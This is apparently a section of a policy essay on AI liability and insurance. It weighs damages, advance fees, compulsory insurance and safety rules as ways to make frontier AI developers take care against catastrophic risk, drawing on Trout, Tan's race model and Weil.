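Terrorism was closer to a true catastrophe. Before September 11, 2001, most policies also covered terrorism without mentioning it. After the attacks, insurers withdrew this cover so abruptly that major building projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. Insurers and property owners also disputed whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. A similar dispute could follow if one flawed AI model caused thousands of separate accidents.

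The market recovered after the US government agreed to share the largest losses. Insurers didn't need to price the risk of another September 11, because taxpayers would bear much of the cost. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured companies less careful. If the government gave AI developers the same guarantee for free, victims would be much better protected. But the guarantee for the catastrophic firm alone would cost taxpayers an average of $950 million a year, and the firm would still have no reason to buy the safety measure.

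## Would a higher charge make AI developers more careful?

A charge can change a developer's behaviour only if the developer expects to pay it. For damages, this depends on how much victims could collect after a disaster. Trout examined developers' finances in mid-2025 and asked whether each could pay $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thinks a sudden bill of that size would probably bankrupt most start-ups.

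The largest start-ups have grown a lot since then. Trout put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion, but in September 2026 the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Reuters. Reuters also reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, compared with Trout's figure of about $2 billion. Both companies could probably raise $20 billion today, unless the accident scared off their investors.

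The victims of a catastrophe would collect much less than an AI developer's high valuation suggests. The valuation is mostly an estimate of future profits, which a company that had just caused a $1 trillion disaster might never make. If OpenAI lost 90% of its value and the victims took over the rest, they would get about $140 billion. Insurance would add little. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and the policies also limit the payout for a single error, however many people sue.

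The table shows what share of a loss a developer could pay with $5 billion, $50 billion (the amount assumed in earlier examples), or $140 billion. The figures for Hurricane Katrina and Covid-19 are estimates that Friedman cites.

| Loss | Developer with $5 billion | Developer with $50 billion | Developer with $140 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 4% | 40% | 100% |
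| $1 trillion | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19, United States only) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Tripling the damages after a $20 billion accident would matter to the richest of these developers, which would have to pay $60 billion instead. After a $1 trillion disaster, it would make no difference to any of them. A fee paid in advance affects all three, because each has to pay it every year to stay in business. Some evidence supports charging in advance. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which find that firms unable to pay for their accidents take less care, and one by Judson Boomhower in which compulsory insurance improved environmental results.

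Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay isn't the main reason that the leading developers take too little care. But he compared their ability to pay with the limit of commercial insurance, not the size of a catastrophe. He also thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He may be right, but a company still owns the cash it holds, whereas it loses the money it pays as a fee. He argues more persuasively that developers have other things to lose.

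### Fear of bankruptcy and fear of falling behind

When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss. In the model, a firm can fail because of an accident or because its business does badly. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take more care than is efficient, meaning more than a firm that could pay for all the harm it caused would take under strict liability. If poor profits are the main threat, it takes even less care than its limited assets would suggest, because spending money on safety makes commercial failure more likely.

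Suppose the firm from the earlier examples, which has $50 billion and a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, also expects future profits worth $300 billion today. A disaster would then cost its owners $350 billion, so the $100 million safety measure that halves the risk would be worth $175 million a year to them, rather than $25 million, and they would buy it. If the firm were worth $1.4 trillion in total, they would pay up to $700 million a year for the measure, although it prevents only $500 million in expected harm each year.

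This changes if the measure also delays the firm's next model. With $300 billion of future profits at stake, even a small increase in the chance of losing to a competitor outweighs the benefit. The table shows how small an increase is enough, and how a yearly fee that falls in proportion to the risk would change the result.

| Yearly fee before the measure | Net yearly gain from the measure, ignoring competition | Firm refuses if the measure raises its yearly chance of commercial failure by more than |
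|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| $950 million (the uncovered expected harm) | $550 million | About 1 in 550 |
| $2.85 billion (three times as much) | $1.5 billion | 1 in 200 |
| $5.7 billion (six times as much) | $2.9 billion | About 1 in 100 |

Competition provides a possible argument for charging more than the full expected harm, separate from society's dislike of large losses. When a safety measure makes one developer fall behind, another usually gains most of the business it loses, so society loses much less than the firm does. A very high fee could outweigh the firm's private loss and lead it to adopt the measure. But the fee would also bring the firm closer to commercial failure and could end projects worth having. Requiring the measure from all competitors at once would be better, because nobody would fall behind by adopting it.

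Trout thinks most AI start-ups worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. They spend heavily, and investors may abandon them if they miss their growth targets. The two largest are less fragile than they were in 2025, so fear of a ruinous accident may now matter more to them. Trout cites studies showing that firms with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, which fits the model. The model's results are less clear for a company that expects either huge success or failure. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that such a firm's care can both rise and fall as its assets grow.

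Fear of bankruptcy also depends on whether the government would let a developer fail. If officials consider the developer essential to the economy or national security, they may give it loans or contracts after a disaster. Its owners would then have less to fear from damages but would still have to pay a fee charged beforehand.

### Racing despite the risk

Competition can be strong enough to make the size of the possible disaster irrelevant to the decision to deploy an AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rival countries, such as the United States and China, that must decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. Two companies could face similar choices.

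In the model, the AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and otherwise each side suffers a loss of *D*. The side that doesn't deploy gets a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are:

- for the side that deploys: (1−*S*)*πV* − (1−*π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other side: *SπV* − (1−*π*)*D*

The expected loss, (1−*π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares them. Each side prefers to deploy first once *V* exceeds

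*I* / [(1−2*S*)*π*],

which doesn't include *D* at all.

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the AI is 90% likely to be safe, a disaster would cost each side $1 trillion, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Each side will deploy once the AI is worth $111 billion. At that value, the winner and loser each expect to lose $100 billion, so neither gains by holding back. The AI would have to be worth $222 billion for the winner to break even, and $333 billion for the two sides combined. Both would still deploy at $111 billion even if a disaster would cost each side $10 trillion.

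A liability that falls only on the side that deploys doesn't cancel out. If that side must pay *P* after a disaster, the threshold (with *S* at zero) becomes

[*I* + (1−*π*)*P*] / *π*.

| Liability of the side that deploys, if a disaster happens | Value at which it deploys |
|---|---|
| None | $111 billion |
| $50 billion | $117 billion |
| $500 billion | $167 billion |
| $1 trillion | $222 billion |
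| $2 trillion | $333 billion |

Tan calls the last row a "double liability rule" because $2 trillion is twice the $1 trillion loss that each side suffers. Since both sides suffer that loss, the charge equals the total harm. Without a race, a liability of $1 trillion would be enough, because the side that deploys would already take its own loss into account. The race removes that incentive, so the liability has to cover both losses.

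A $50 billion liability is closer to what a company could pay, but it barely raises the threshold. Charging in advance works better here too. Tan describes the liability as collateral that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate, whether or not harm follows, but the equation counts the payment only in the 10% of cases that end in disaster. If the developer forfeits the money in every case, $50 billion raises the threshold to $167 billion. Forfeiting $200 billion, the expected harm to both sides from a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion, raises it as far as a $2 trillion liability paid only after a disaster.

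The result that *D* doesn't matter depends on the strong assumption that holding back doesn't make a disaster less likely, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Suppose instead that holding back halves the chance of disaster, perhaps because the rival would use the extra time for testing. The threshold rises to $167 billion if each side could lose $1 trillion, and to $667 billion if each could lose $10 trillion. Tan also cites a RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that a large enough shared loss can make cooperation stable if the rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins.

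Believing that a rival is careless has the opposite effect. If each side thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe but its rival's only 85%, the threshold falls to $56 billion. It falls further as the possible disaster gets worse, so the developers who worry most about catastrophe may race hardest.

The race is less intense if the loser still gets something. In the example, guaranteeing the loser a third of the AI's value would raise the threshold to $333 billion, the same level that a $2 trillion liability would produce. Companies that sell AI already share a market, so the winner-takes-all version of the model probably exaggerates the pressure on them. That version may better describe competition between countries, but no court could make a country pay $2 trillion.

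### Developers who think their systems are safe

The analysis so far applies to a developer who knows how likely a disaster is. In practice, as described earlier, people tend to either ignore very small probabilities or exaggerate them. Trout adds that optimists may know the average risk but believe their own is lower. Research finds that managers make similar errors, although older firms in industries that have already had disasters handle these risks better.

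Frontier AI is a young industry with many start-ups, and Trout notes that their founders are known for overconfidence. Competition may also favor overconfidence, since the fastest developer is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Even managers who know the true risk may have little reason to act on it. A manager who stays five years at the catastrophic firm has a 99.5% chance of leaving before any disaster.

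Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. These are signs of neglect but don't measure its extent, and they predate the systems of 2026.

Overconfident managers respond less to the threat of damages, but they still respond to a fee based on someone else's estimate of the risk. If the catastrophic firm's managers think the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, they will expect damages of $5 million a year instead of $50 million. If they think the chance is zero, no amount of damages will influence them. But if the firm owes a $950 million fee and the safety measure would halve it, the managers have a reason to buy the measure even if they think it is useless.

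### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout cites strong evidence of this among drivers. But insurers also have reasons to prevent accidents. A research institute set up by American car insurers rated how well cars protect people in crashes long before the federal road-safety agency did. In another study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

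Trout's best example for AI is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American reactor owners realised that one company's failure could ruin them all. They created an organisation to inspect one another's plants and an insurer that they own jointly. A company has to join the inspection organisation to buy cover from the insurer, and the inspections affect its premiums. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of an industry policing itself.

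It is less clear how much of that success is due to insurance. Private insurers covered the public's losses before Three Mile Island, and the accident happened anyway. The fright it gave the owners, and a regulator that could take away their licences, may have improved safety more than the premiums did. Trout concludes that insurers work best when their customers own them, when policies are large and when the losses would be catastrophic, since an insurer can't wait for a series of disasters before working out what to charge.

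Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more pessimistic lesson from cybersecurity in their 2025 article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. According to Trout, they say that insurers help companies reduce their liability by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. This lowers what the company pays but increases the danger, because others can't learn from what went wrong. Similarly, after the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer. When evidence of poor practices began to emerge, other reactor owners pressed for a settlement, which kept the rest of the evidence out of court.

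This is a serious objection to higher damages in particular, because they would give developers more reason to conceal problems as well as more reason to be safe. Near-miss damages would do the same. Trout accepts that this is the worst way for insurance to fail and recommends strict liability, which gives lawyers less to argue about. A company that has to pay whether or not it was careless gains little by hiding its carelessness, but it could still hide evidence that its system caused the harm.

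### When a charge stops useful work

Developers don't receive all the benefits of AI. A company that helps discover a drug can't charge for every year of life the drug saves. If it has to pay for all the harm it might cause but is paid for only part of the good it does, it may give up work that society would want it to continue.

Suppose the catastrophic firm makes $750 million a year before any charges or safety spending, and other people gain $2 billion a year from its work beyond what they pay it. As before, it can buy the $100 million measure that halves the risk. The table compares three charges and includes a 40% collective risk premium as a real cost to society in every row.

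| What the firm expects to pay for | What it does | Its profit | Yearly gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectible damages only | Continues without the measure | $700 million | $1.35 billion |
| Full expected harm | Continues with the measure | $150 million | $1.95 billion |
| Full expected harm plus the 40% premium | Stops | None | None |

Charging the full expected harm gives the best result here. Adding the premium gives the worst result, even though the premium is correct, because the firm ignores the $2 billion that other people gain and stops. Without the measure, charging the full expected harm would also make the firm stop.

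Companies have withdrawn vaccines from the American market because of liability risk, as *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes. A vaccine also protects people who never buy it, so its maker bears the legal risk without being paid for much of the benefit.

Weil replies that society should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on others. The firm in the last row of the table would continue if it received a subsidy of slightly more than $50 million a year, and it would still buy the safety measure. Weil argues that undercharging for harm makes sense only if full liability would destroy more benefit than it prevents in harm, and if governments have no better way to reward the benefit. His argument is sound in principle, but it requires a government to pay the subsidy as reliably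 as it collects the charge.

A charge can also push development into countries that don't have one. Suppose it halves the risk from developers who stay, but those who leave become twice as dangerous. Total risk then falls only if less than a third of the activity leaves. A large country can limit this by charging every developer that sells there, wherever it is based, but that wouldn't reach those that don't sell there. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce one another's damages awards, but doubts it is feasible.

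Bankruptcy could have a similar effect. Friedman warns that if a careful developer fails, its staff and technology may go to less scrupulous owners or foreign competitors. He would therefore consider keeping some firms in business after a disaster. This would protect their safety work but also weaken the threat of losing everything.

### Liability or safety rules?

Some of these problems might be easier to solve with rules than with prices. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. According to Weil, they doubt that liability can deal with very large harms. They also worry that courts adapt too slowly, that strict liability could discourage innovation, and that irrational developers will go ahead regardless of the legal risk.

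Weil thinks liability should be central and regulation should fill the gaps, mainly because liability makes developers look for precautions that regulators don't yet know about. A developer that only has to follow regulations can stop looking once it complies. He would have legislatures set the liability rules early to address the worry that courts are slow, and require insurance to address the worry that developers are irrational.

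The two sides also disagree about whether AI law should follow nuclear law. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest the Price-Anderson Act as a possible model, with its capped liability, compulsory insurance and strict safety rules. Weil objects that regulators know how to make reactors safe, so they can rely on safety rules to control the risk above the liability cap. Weil argues that they can't do this for AI, which makes it more important that developers bear that risk themselves.

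Weil is more persuasive about discovering new precautions than about the largest disasters. For those, he proposes punitive damages for near misses, but a near miss may never happen, or the damages may exceed what the developer can pay. He also concedes that liability can't handle some harms, such as political disinformation, and that private companies may be unable to defend their models against hackers working for a foreign state. He accepts that rules and direct government help may be necessary in such cases.

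*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) also proposes making liability the main form of regulation, but would divide it between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems, according to where the harm comes from. This division matters for the size of the charge too, because charging a developer more for an accident that only the deploying business could have prevented makes nobody more careful, unless the developer can pass the charge on or refuse to supply careless customers.

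Rules and liability can also be more effective together than either is alone. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and a flawed system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. A $30 million test would reveal the flaw. The developer can pay at most $50 billion in damages and expects to earn $300 million a year from releasing the system.

If the developer knew that the system was flawed, it would expect to pay $500 million a year in damages and would cancel the release, which would leave it $200 million better off. But the test has only a 10% chance of finding a flaw, so it is worth $20 million to the developer, less than its $30 million cost, and the developer releases the system untested. If a law required the test, the developer would learn about any flaw and cancel the release to avoid liability, even though it could pay only a twentieth of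 the harm. The $30 million test would spare society an expected net loss of $970 million in the first year.

The combination works only if the damages exceed the profit from releasing a flawed system. If releasing it would earn $600 million a year, the developer would do so even after the test revealed the flaw. The government would then have to ban the release or charge a large enough fee in advance.
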